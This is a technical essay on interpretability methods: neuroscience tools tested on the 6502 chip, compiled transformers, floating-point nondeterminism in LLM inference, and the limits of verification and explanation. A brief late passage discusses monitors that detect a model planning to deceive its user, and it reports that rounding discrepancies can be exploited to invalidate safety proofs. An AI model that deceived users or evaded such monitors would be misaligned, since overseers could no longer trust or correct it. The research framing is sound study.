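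This is better than reading a label off a tuning curve, because the explanation has to predict new cases. The texts are also far more varied than the games, each of which shows only a few colours. But the procedure would not reliably catch the brightness mistake, since brightness does predict when those transistors switch. To catch it, a researcher has to intervene, for example by changing the feature's strength and checking whether the output changes as the label implies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats a feature as scientifically useful only if causal tests support its interpretation.

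### Correlations and Granger causality

Jonas and Kording next picked 64 transistors at random from those with near-average spike rates. Most pairs were barely correlated, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent failed badly at predicting how many would switch at the same time. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nerve cells.

The pattern needs no elaborate explanation. If N transistors each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

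$$N\sigma^2\left(1 + (N-1)\rho\right)$$

For 64 equally variable transistors with a pairwise correlation of only 0.05, the variance of their summed activity is 4.15 times what independence predicts. Any weak influence that all the transistors share could produce this increase, so we can infer little from it about what the chip is computing.

Averages over regions of the chip were no more informative. They had "rhythms" and a spread of frequencies much like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation.

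Neuroscientists use *Granger causality* to work out which brain regions influence others. X "Granger-causes" Y if the past values of X and Y together predict Y better than the past values of Y alone. Applied to the regional averages, the method correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds the results of arithmetic) and that the instruction decoder affects the status bits. However, it also linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers.

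Wang and Kording later measured how well such methods do on individual transistors. They used their interventions to establish which transistors affect which, then used each method to rank pairs of transistors from recordings alone. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is high when the true causal pairs come near the top. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality scored 0.13, no better than simple correlation. A transformer trained on known causal pairs from the other half of the chip scored 0.48.

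Granger causality does better than random guessing, which would score around 0.01 in one stretch of the recording because only about 300 of 36,000 pairs were causal. But most of its top-ranked links would still be false, and the better method had to be trained on thousands of interventions on the same chip before it could work without them. Interpretability researchers can usually avoid this problem by intervening on the network directly.

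### Six components

Jonas and Kording also looked for patterns across all the transistors at once. They put the activity in a table X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each time step, and approximated it as a product of two smaller tables:

$$X \approx WH$$

H contains the activity of six components over time, and W shows how strongly each transistor follows each component. No entry in either table can be negative, so the components can only add to one another. The number six was chosen by hand because it gave the most interpretable results.

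They compared the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One component closely tracked the processor's clock, and another tracked it in the opposite phase. A third tracked the read-write signal, which indicates whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

These signals are real and important, since nothing runs without the clock. But every program uses them, so they can't explain what distinguishes Space Invaders from other programs. They also don't explain how the chip adds two numbers. The researchers could identify the signals partly because they had a list to compare with. Someone without it might have noticed a regular beat but would have struggled to identify the read-write signal.

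The closest method in interpretability is dictionary learning, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to write an activation vector h as

$$h \approx \sum_i a_i\varphi_i$$

where the φᵢ are directions and most of the strengths aᵢ are zero for any given input. It uses more directions than h has dimensions, whereas the 6502 analysis squeezed 3,510 transistors into six components. With so few, a factorisation mostly finds signals that affect a large part of the chip. A sparse autoencoder has room for something as specific as "the preceding token was Marta".

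Linear methods also suit a transformer better than a processor. The output of an AND gate is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear factorisation tends to miss what the gates do. A transformer's layers read the residual stream largely through matrix multiplication, which is linear, so researchers have some reason to look for directions in it.

### What the experiment left out

Jonas and Kording described their work as a check on the naive use of these methods, and a neuroscientist who found a Donkey Kong transistor would presumably run more experiments before publishing. *The Economist*'s cover, according to the blog post *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), called the neuroscience toolkit "faulty", which goes too far. But these are standard methods that graduate students learn, and nobody can check the results from a brain against a known right answer.

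Using games was a bigger weakness, because a game uses much of the processor at once, while neuroscientists try to design tasks that involve only one kind of processing. Jonas and Kording agreed that breaking transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Researchers can easily arrange this on a processor, but it is very hard to do in a brain. Language models are somewhere in between, because researchers can write any prompt they like, but even a short prompt involves grammar, word meanings and position.

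Jonas and Kording also thought that someone who knew about binary numbers and adders might have found an adder by looking for one. A one-bit adder has three inputs (two digits and a carry) and two outputs (a digit and a new carry). A researcher who suspects a region is an adder can set the inputs to all eight combinations and check the outputs. A random function would have a 1 in 65,536 (4⁸) chance of passing. But there are about 7.2 billion ways to choose three transistors from 3,510, so a blind search could still produce many false adders, and the researcher would need the wiring to narrow the search.

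The wiring was available because a group called Visual6502 had already reconstructed it from photographs. They dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid and took 72 pictures through a microscope, 342 megapixels in all. They then used software and manual labelling to identify the metal and silicon regions, mark the transistors and trace the wires between them.

The group succeeded because they knew what transistors and gates look like. That knowledge even let them locate another 1,018 transistors, which pull wires up to a high voltage unless something else pulls the wires down. The photographs didn't capture the layer that identifies these transistors, but the group knew that gates of this type need them and inferred their locations from the rest of the wiring. Their knowledge would have helped much less with an electronic circuit designed by artificial evolution.

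An algorithm can identify some of a processor's parts without such knowledge. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) describes one that groups transistors by position and wiring. In the part of the 6502 that holds three of its registers, it found separate groups of transistors that store bits, that mostly serve as inverters, and that connect the registers to the data bus. An engineer can recognise these groups, but the algorithm doesn't explain what a register is for.

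*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the 6502 result to large language models and argues that the gap between their parts and their computation is far wider than in the processor. The size of the gap is a fair concern, but the analogy is weaker than it looks, because interpretability researchers know the network's architecture and every weight, which together are the equivalent of the netlist. They can also test for a specific algorithm, such as induction, as an engineer could test for an adder. Their difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of the algorithms to look for.

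It is also unclear how much someone has to know to "understand" a processor. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, propose that this person should be able to name, without relying on brute force, a minimal set of changes that would make the system behave as requested. The table of broken transistors passes this test if the request is to stop Donkey Kong but leave Pitfall running, but it doesn't help if the request is to make the processor subtract instead of add. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general procedure can satisfy their definition for every system, but they give examples of systems for which it can be satisfied.

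### Transformers with known programs

Jonas and Kording recommended testing analysis methods on processors because how a processor works is already known. Interpretability researchers can make their own test cases by writing a program and then turning it into a neural network. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this conversion.

Tracr's programs use a small language called RASP, whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations on one position at a time become MLPs, and operations that select other positions and average their values become attention heads. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

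| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An MLP computes the second row, and an attention head averages it to get the third. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input and the other two hold one row each. If an interpretability tool can't find the "is it an x?" variable in this network, the researcher knows that the tool missed something. (The program is one correct explanation of the network. As the XOR example showed, there may be others.)

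One objection to compiled networks is that they are too tidy. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) notes that they are readable because of the compiler rather than training. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features they didn't need and put less important ones in superposition.

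Rousell's *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation* goes further with a language that lets programmers choose overlapping directions for features and supports the way many current models encode position. One compiled example is an idealised version of induction. After text of the form "A B … A", it gives B a score of 1.04 and the other letters shown about −0.04.

Compiled networks can also test whether a tool detects the mechanism or only the behaviour. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) uses two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks the pair with a joint rule, and the other checks separately whether the previous letter is "a" and the current one is "b". Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. To tell them apart, the paper's method changes the strength of particular directions inside the network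 and compares how the outputs respond.

Language models have recently begun to write such networks. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), frontier models received a game's description and source code and produced the weights of a network to play it. In one network, only 815 of 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many units behaved like on/off switches. These networks are less certain test cases than Tracr's, because a model's notes about its design may not match what the network's weights do. A network can also run a computer. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on Qwenputer, a computer compiled into the weights of a pretrained language model.

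A tool that passes a test on a compiled network may still fail on a trained one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that even among test models made by training, interpretability depends strongly on the training method. Failure on a compiled network is more informative, since a tool that can't find a variable that has its own dimension is unlikely to find one in superposition.

### Interpretability methods on the 6502

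Several of the researchers who counted the explanations of XOR later helped test more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation on systems whose correct explanation was known (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*). The systems included a Tracr transformer and the 6502, which the team simulated at the level of transistors, gates and instructions.

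They avoided the problem with the games by running single instructions. For each pair of levels, they compared the contents of the registers and status flags. They also made a faulty version in which the highest bit of the accumulator was always 0, so 200, for example, became 72. A useful score should accept the correct explanation and reject the faulty one.

Across the whole benchmark, scores based on interventions were the most reliable. But interchange intervention accuracy, the patching score from the pair-matching example, missed some errors in a set of smaller tests. In one test, the system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the explanation has m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Suppose we run both with x = 1 and patch in m from a run with x = 2. The system's m is 4 and the explanation's is 6, but both give z = 7. The score compares only the outputs, so it finds no error. If we instead set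 m to 6 in both, the system gives 9 and the explanation gives 7.

The seriousness of this mistake is debatable, because measuring m in different units would make the explanation exactly right. A more worrying test involved a backup path that became active only when two supposedly irrelevant variables took different values. Méloux and colleagues therefore proposed a score calculated by also disturbing the parts an explanation leaves out. It caught the errors in all six smaller tests. On the 6502, however, there was nothing extra to disturb, because the comparison left no variables out.

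The processor test was also much easier than the 2017 test. The researchers supplied the mapping, all three levels used the same registers and flags, and no variable was a single transistor. The test therefore shows that scoring can confirm a correct account of the 6502 and detect a dead bit, but not that a tool could discover the account. Wang and Kording started from individual transistors, but they looked for causal links between pairs rather than for larger parts such as registers. A more direct test would be to train a sparse autoencoder on the transistor states and count how many of the registers and adders it recovers without labels.

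## How much results vary between machines, and how much explanations miss

A simulated 6502 that starts Donkey Kong from the same state goes through the same sequence of bits every time, so an explanation of one run covers them all. Language models on GPUs are often less repeatable, and the same weights and prompt can produce different texts on two machines, or on one machine an hour apart. How much this matters for explaining a network depends on how large the differences are compared with what explanations already leave out.

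### Sums that depend on their order

Floating-point addition can give different totals in different orders, because the chip rounds after every step. In BF16, 256 + 1 gives 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 also gives 256. But 1 + 1 is 2, and 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. With one more 1 to add, three totals are possible:

| Order in which the chip adds 256, 1, 1 and 1 | BF16 result |
|---|---|
| From left to right | 256 |
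| In two halves, (256 + 1) + (1 + 1) | 258 |
| From right to left | 260 |

(The exact total, 259, isn't a BF16 number.)

Keeping the running totals in FP32 doesn't remove the problem, because the kernel usually rounds the finished total to BF16 before writing it to memory. If the total is almost halfway between two BF16 numbers, a tiny difference in FP32 can change which one it rounds to. The stored activation then differs by a full BF16 step, and later layers compute with the changed value.

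Anything that changes the order of addition can therefore change the output. For example, splitting an MLP across four chips instead of eight groups the same products into four larger partial sums instead of eight, which changes the rounding.

Results also depend on the type of chip. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that software libraries select different matrix multiplication kernels on different GPUs. They ran the same automatic search for the fastest kernel settings on three NVIDIA models, the A100, L40S and H100. The search chose the same settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine matrix sizes. The matrix units also compute their internal sums in ways that NVIDIA doesn't document and that vary between chip generations.

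### Why one user gets different answers

Results also depend on how many other people are using the server. Servers process requests from many users together, in a *batch*, to reduce memory transfers. The batch size affects how a kernel divides its sums.

Suppose a matrix multiplication has 1,024 × 1,024 outputs and the kernel computes them in tiles of 128 × 128. That makes 64 tiles, but an A100 has 108 multiprocessors, so 44 would be idle. Splitting each dot product between several multiprocessors and then adding the partial sums can be faster. With a larger batch, there are enough tiles to occupy every multiprocessor, and one multiprocessor can compute a whole dot product.

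The matrix sizes in this example come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post by Horace He for the AI company Thinking Machines. The post also demonstrates the effect by multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669. That is small compared with the terms of each sum (4,096 products, some as large as a million), but exact arithmetic would give no difference.

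Attention has a similar problem. Servers keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 and has to attend to 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. It needs five blocks if it handles the two groups separately (three for the cached tokens and two for the new ones), but four if it handles all 128 together. Online softmax rescales its totals from block to block, so the rounding differs between the two cases.

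Many accounts instead blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar one. Thinking Machines rejects this explanation for text generation. A GPU can repeat the same BF16 matrix multiplication 1,000 times and produce identical bits every time. Kernels for text generation normally combine their partial sums in a fixed order, regardless of which finishes first. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore return the same answers.

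The server's output is a fixed function of the whole batch of requests, but each user supplies only part of that batch. Someone who submits the same prompt twice may share the chip with seven other requests the first time and thirty the second, so the server looks random to them. *Batch-invariant* kernels solve this by giving the same result for a request regardless of the size of the batch.

### How far the answers drift

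Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test results. They ran four models with seven or eight billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. All four used *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable token and so adds no deliberate randomness. Each model took the same tests in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32.

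The table shows standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 | Accuracy, FP32 | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) | Answer length, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
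| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes these results as variation of up to 9% in accuracy and 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the highest and lowest results were further apart than that. With 12 configurations, a standard deviation of 9.15 points means the best and worst scores differ by at least 17 points.

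AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, though. If a model had an independent 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its accuracy would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. The first model's score therefore varied about as much as it would have by chance alone. On a test with 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The most likely explanation is that rounding changes which borderline problems a model solves, without making it better or worse at mathematics.

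FP32 removed nearly all of this variation. In FP32, no model's accuracy had a standard deviation above 0.37 points on the 500-problem test or an easy programming test. FP16 usually reduced the variation too, but one reasoning model varied more with it on AIME.

### From a rounding error to a different text

In its last step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the higher-scoring one is eᵍ times as probable as the other. Rounding can change which token is most probable only if g for the top two tokens is about as small as the rounding error.

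Yuan and colleagues show one such case, in which two runs produced the same text up to a certain position. In one run, the most probable next tokens were "know" at 49.75% and "have" at 43.91%. In the other, they were "have" at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities implies a difference of ln(49.75/43.91), or 0.125, between the two tokens' scores, and the second implies practically none. Neighbouring BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them was enough to remove the lead of "know".

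Most tokens aren't so close. Fu and colleagues compared token probabilities between runs, instead of the generated text, up to the first token where the texts diverged. They put test questions into batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other randomly chosen questions, and ran them on three NVIDIA GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. All four models and all the chips gave similar results.

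Softmax explains part of this pattern. If a token with probability p gets a slightly different score, its probability changes by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta s$$

where Δs is the change in the score. For a change of 0.125, this is 3.1 percentage points at p = 0.5, which matches what happened to "know", but only 0.12 points at p = 0.99. The formula doesn't explain everything, since it predicts less variation at 0.9 than at 0.5, while Fu and colleagues found roughly the same amount across that range.

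Near-ties may be rare at any one position, but a long answer has many positions where one could change a token. If the chance of a changed token is one in 1,000 at each step, a 100-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing one, and a 10,000-token answer is almost certain to. This is one reason reasoning models vary so much. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two tokens are often nearly tied in these models' outputs.

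The first changed token becomes part of the model's input, so the two runs would continue to differ even if all later arithmetic were exact.

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After 1,000 tokens, there were 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

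### What it costs to make machines agree

With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers with these kernels took 42 seconds instead of 26, although Thinking Machines had done little to optimise them. The kernels make results repeatable on one type of chip, but the same request may still produce different bits on another type.

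The simplest way to reduce differences between types of chip is to do everything in FP32, but this doubles the memory needed for the weights. Yuan and colleagues therefore designed LayerCast, which stores weights in BF16 and converts each matrix to FP32 just before using it. According to Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast reduces the share of problems on which runs diverge to below 3.4%, while using 34% less memory than full FP32.

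LayerCast reduces rounding errors but doesn't hold the order of addition constant. Cooper and colleagues tested it on seven matrix multiplications, and none gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The differences were about 10,000 times smaller than BF16 rounding noise, so they rarely changed a token, but they still could.

Their own system, ReproFuse, makes the order depend only on the sizes of the matrices. It also avoids the matrix units and uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, whose rounding follows a published standard on every chip. All seven multiplications then gave identical bits on the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, another remedy, mainly because it reads the weights in 16 bits and converts them on the chip. Ordinary BF16 inference, however, can use the much faster matrix units. ReproFuse covers only the multiplications by weight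 matrices, so attention could still differ between chips.

Some differences that look like rounding errors come from differences in the prompt. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template includes the current date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the GPUs received different prompts. This alone made up to 37.6% of the outputs diverge. They held the date constant for all the results they report.

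### Which run an explanation is about

Suppose a researcher wants to explain why Qwen3 wrote that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York". Up to that point, all 1,000 runs had the same text and almost the same activations, so an explanation of how the model recalls Feynman's birthplace, and why "Queens, New York" and "New York City" both got high scores, applies to every run. An explanation of why one particular run said "New York City" also has to mention the batch. No single explanation of the complete answer can fit all the runs, because there were 80 different answers.

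Explaining the scores is safer than explaining the chosen token. If an attention head adds 2 to the score of "Queens", it will add very nearly 2 on any machine, but the choice between two tied tokens can differ between machines.

Researchers can also study a past answer without reproducing it. They feed the recorded text back into the model and compute the activations at each position. A small difference at the 103rd token can't lead to a different 104th, because the text is already fixed. The activations come from the text the user saw, though they still contain rounding errors.

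In a patching experiment, if the patched run has a different batch size from the original, a change of 0.1 in a score may be due to rounding rather than the patch. Keeping the batch and the kernels the same avoids this, and repeating the unpatched run at several batch sizes shows how much rounding alone changes the score.

### Proofs that fail for the program

Rounding is a more serious problem for claims about every possible input. In neural network verification, researchers try to prove that every input within a certain range produces an output within an allowed range. For instance, they might prove that no tiny change to a particular photograph alters the network's label for it. These proofs usually ignore rounding and treat weights and activations as exact real numbers.

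Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show how such a proof can fail. SoftSign is a function that some networks apply to their neurons:

$$\text{SoftSign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x|+1}$$

In exact arithmetic, the fraction x/(x + 1) never decreases as x increases from zero. In FP32, it is 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to 15.00000286 should give 16.00000286, but FP32 numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the chip rounds up to 16.0000038. The denominator therefore grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the fraction shrinks.

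A drop of 6 parts in 100 million will rarely matter in practice, but even one such drop makes a proof that a function never decreases wrong about the program. Manino and colleagues report that attackers who understand the arithmetic can exploit such discrepancies, which are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing tools produce. Similarly, a proof that the pair-matching network is correct in exact arithmetic doesn't hold for its E4M3 version.

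The alternative is to verify the program itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues collected 912 small C programs, from single functions up to networks with 170,000 weights, for which they already knew the right verdict, and ran eight software verification tools on them. On average, the tools reached the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, while the best tools that assume exact arithmetic can handle more than a million neurons.

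Even a successful proof would cover only one order of addition. The C programs specify that order, but a GPU library may choose a different one for each chip and batch size, and the proof would have to cover them all. Kernels with a fixed order, such as ReproFuse's, would at least leave only one program to verify. The proof would also assume that the compiler and the chip work correctly.

### What explanations leave out

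These discrepancies can be compared with the errors in the explanations themselves, for which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful figure. The team at Anthropic built a *replacement model* for an 18-layer language model, in which more interpretable parts take over the work of the MLPs. These parts, called cross-layer transcoders, read the residual stream and represent it with a small number of active features. Each feature contributes to the outputs of the MLPs in its own layer and in later ones. Because the features interact in a simple way, researchers can draw a graph of how they lead to a particular output.

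The largest replacement model, which keeps only what the features capture, had the same most probable next token as the original model on 50% of prompts.

The corresponding rate for rounding is much lower. In the Feynman experiment, the runs made about 103,000 token choices up to and including the first disagreement, and only eight, or 1 in 13,000, differed from the majority. Reasoning models disagree more often. Cooper and colleagues say that Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations diverged within about the first 100 tokens on practically every problem. For that to happen so reliably, at least one of the 12 must have disagreed with the others at roughly one position in 25. This is a rough comparison between different models and prompts, but even one in 25 is far below one in two. Going from the network to an explanation therefore loses much more than going from the network to the chip.

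Researchers usually study a prompt with a local version of the replacement model rather than the full one. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains that the local version adds back the difference between the transcoders' output and the original MLPs' output. It matches the original model on that prompt only because it includes the part that nobody has explained. It also keeps the attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't show why an attention head attended to one token and not another.

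Some recent results are more encouraging. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that large language models are much easier to read than researchers had believed. His preliminary estimate is that about 90% of the neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) have one main job. In *I Can See Everything* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz calls the work important but thinks the excitement about it went too far, and he doesn't expect interpretability to be solved soon.

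testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports a second result from Goodfire. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model increased its *loss*, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.9%. So a small share of the activations does most of the work on any given input. That makes the job of explaining them smaller, but it is still necessary to explain how the remaining 8% produce the output. Knowing the main job of each neuron isn't enough for this, just as a list of what every employee does isn't an account of how a company reached a decision.

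### How precise an explanation should be

It is hard to say whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small. The essay *Dmitry's Koan* makes the general point: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." A table of which words tend to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the improvement in loss between an untrained network and a large Llama model, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of Llama. An explanation that accounted for all of the improvement would have to include every bit of noise the network picked up in training, which nobody wants either.

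The essay argues that even an explanation of everything that helps the model predict text is too much to ask for. A network can memorise a quotation from an obscure piece of fan fiction, and the part that stores it will slightly reduce the loss, but an explanation that had to list all such cases would be useless.

It proposes stating an explanation's intended level of precision and then testing the explanation at that level. If an explanation is meant to hold at a certain loss, the researcher repeats the experiment on a weaker version of the model that has this loss, such as an earlier training checkpoint. If the supposed circuit is missing from the weaker model, the explanation depends on finer details than the researcher intended.

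Rounding limits how much precision we can reasonably expect from an explanation. If a token's score varies by 0.1 between machines, there is little point in requiring an explanation to predict it to within 0.01, unless the explanation also specifies the kernels. Current explanations are so imprecise that this limit hardly affects them.

Some of the largest interpretability teams no longer make completeness their main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team announced a similar change in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but that a complete account has proven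 difficult. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

Lindsey is more optimistic about translating activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One language model describes an activation vector in words, and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The error in the rebuilt vector gives some idea of how much the description left out. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a human reader takes them to mean, and even a perfect description of a vector wouldn't explain how the network computed it. To monitor its models, Anthropic uses tools that turn activations into text, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

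Missing detail matters less for a monitor, because it doesn't have to predict the next token correctly to detect that a model is planning to deceive its user. A monitor can therefore be useful at a level of precision where the replacement model would fail half the time.

### When rounding still decides the outcome

Rounding can still change which action an AI agent takes. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe agents that turn generated text into actions such as searching a database or editing code. A customer support agent that gets the same message twice might ask a clarifying question the first time and pass the case to a human the second time. The most direct cause is the random sampling most agents use to choose tokens, but Hydari and Iqbal also list batch effects and numerical details, which remain when sampling is off. If "ask" and "escalate" are nearly tied, the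 other requests in the batch can determine which action the agent takes.

A researcher investigating such an incident can start with the scores at the first token where the two runs differ. If the two candidate tokens score within 0.1 of each other, rounding is enough to explain the difference, and there may be no feature or circuit behind it. If one token leads by 5 in the first run and trails by 5 in the second, rounding is very unlikely to be the cause, and the researcher should check that both runs had exactly the same prompt, including the date.

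## When rounding changes what a network learns or computes

Rounding rarely affects the output of a finished model unless two tokens are nearly tied. Training is more vulnerable because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Rounding errors that are consistently in the same direction can build up in those weights, and the network may learn a different algorithm or none at all.

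Researchers can test whether rounding causes an effect by computing the same formula in a different way. For example, they can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding but not the exact total. If the effect disappears, rounding must play a part, because the formula hasn't changed. If the effect survives large changes in rounding, it probably has another cause.

### Nonlinear computation in a linear network

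Most networks apply a nonlinear function such as ReLU between layers. Without one, the layers are equivalent to a single layer, because multiplying by three weight matrices in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product. OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017) describes a network whose layers are equivalent to a single layer in exact arithmetic but not when run on a GPU.

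The smallest ordinary positive number in FP32, u, is 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The next number up is only 2⁻¹⁴⁹ larger, so the gap between 0 and u is about 8 million times as wide as the gap just above u. Chips can fill the gap below u with extra numbers called denormals, but TensorFlow, the library OpenAI used, turned them off for everything except matrix multiplication. In all other operations, results smaller than u became zero.

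OpenAI gives the example of adding 2.5u, −1.6u and u, which should make 1.9u. If the chip adds from left to right, it first gets 0.9u, replaces that with 0, then adds u and ends with u. If it adds −1.6u and u first, it gets −0.6u, replaces that with 0 and ends with 2.5u.

A network can use this effect to compute. Suppose two inputs are each 0 (off) or 1.5u (on). We add them, subtract 2.25u, then add 2.25u back.

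| Inputs that are on | Sum | After subtracting 2.25u | Final result | Exact result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −2.25u | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1.5u | −0.75u, which becomes 0 | 2.25u | 1.5u |
| Both | 3u | 0.75u, which becomes 0 | 2.25u | 3u |

In exact arithmetic, the last two steps cancel and the result is the sum. On the chip, the result shows whether at least one input is on. No linear function can do this, because turning on the second input would have to change the result when the first is off but not when the first is on.

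OpenAI's network had three weight matrices and classified images of handwritten digits. Its code divided the activations by 2¹²⁵ to bring them near u, then multiplied the outputs by 2¹²⁵. A linear network of this kind classified 92% of test images correctly when trained with backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients, and 96.7% when trained with a method called evolution strategies.

Backpropagation couldn't find the trick because it applies a derivative rule to each operation in the code. The rule for subtracting a constant gives a slope of 1 everywhere, so backpropagation computes the gradient of the linear network in the code. But on the chip, the result of x − 2.25u stays at zero while the exact answer is between −u and u, and then jumps. Evolution strategies instead make small random changes to the weights, run the network and move the weights towards the changes that improved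 the score, which is based on the chip's rounded results.

OpenAI changed the training method between these two results, so the accuracies alone don't prove that rounding was responsible. However, in exact arithmetic this network would be a linear classifier however it was trained, and linear classifiers usually get about 92% on these images. A more direct test would be to run the same trained weights with denormals turned back on, which should make the accuracy fall sharply.

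Someone who studied this network but ignored rounding would multiply the three matrices together and describe an algorithm the network doesn't follow. The correct description depends on a software setting as well as the weights and the chip.

Ordinary rounding isn't linear either. In BF16, adding 256 to 1, 2 and 3 and then subtracting it gives 0, 2 and 4. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that, for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network gives exactly the function's rounded values. This holds even if the network has no activation function and so would be linear in exact arithmetic. They also show that a fixed sequence of floating-point additions and multiplications, with no loops or branches, can reproduce any floating-point program that halts.

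This is possible because a format has finitely many numbers, so the network only has to match a finite table. The theorem guarantees that such networks exist, but not that training would find them.

Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, prove a related result about gradients with respect to the input. A network can have almost any outputs together with almost any gradients, as computed by backpropagation software. For example, it could classify every image correctly while the software computed a gradient of zero for all of them. This is a little worrying because interpretability researchers often use such gradients to estimate which parts of an input mattered. But these networks are constructed for the proof, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one.

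### Large values in a few coordinates

In large language models, some coordinates of the residual stream contain values up to 20 times as large as those in any other coordinate. Tim Dettmers drew attention to these outliers, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated their cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023). In their 200-million-weight model, a typical layer had outliers in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates.

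This is surprising because nothing in a transformer's main equations makes one coordinate different from another. Suppose we rotate the residual stream with a matrix R, so that h becomes Rh, and replace every matrix W that reads from the stream with WRᵀ. Each reading matrix then computes WRᵀRh, which equals Wh. If we make a similar change to the matrices that write to the stream, the model's outputs stay the same. We would therefore expect a large feature to point in an arbitrary direction and contribute only about 1/36 of its size (1/√1,280) to each coordinate.

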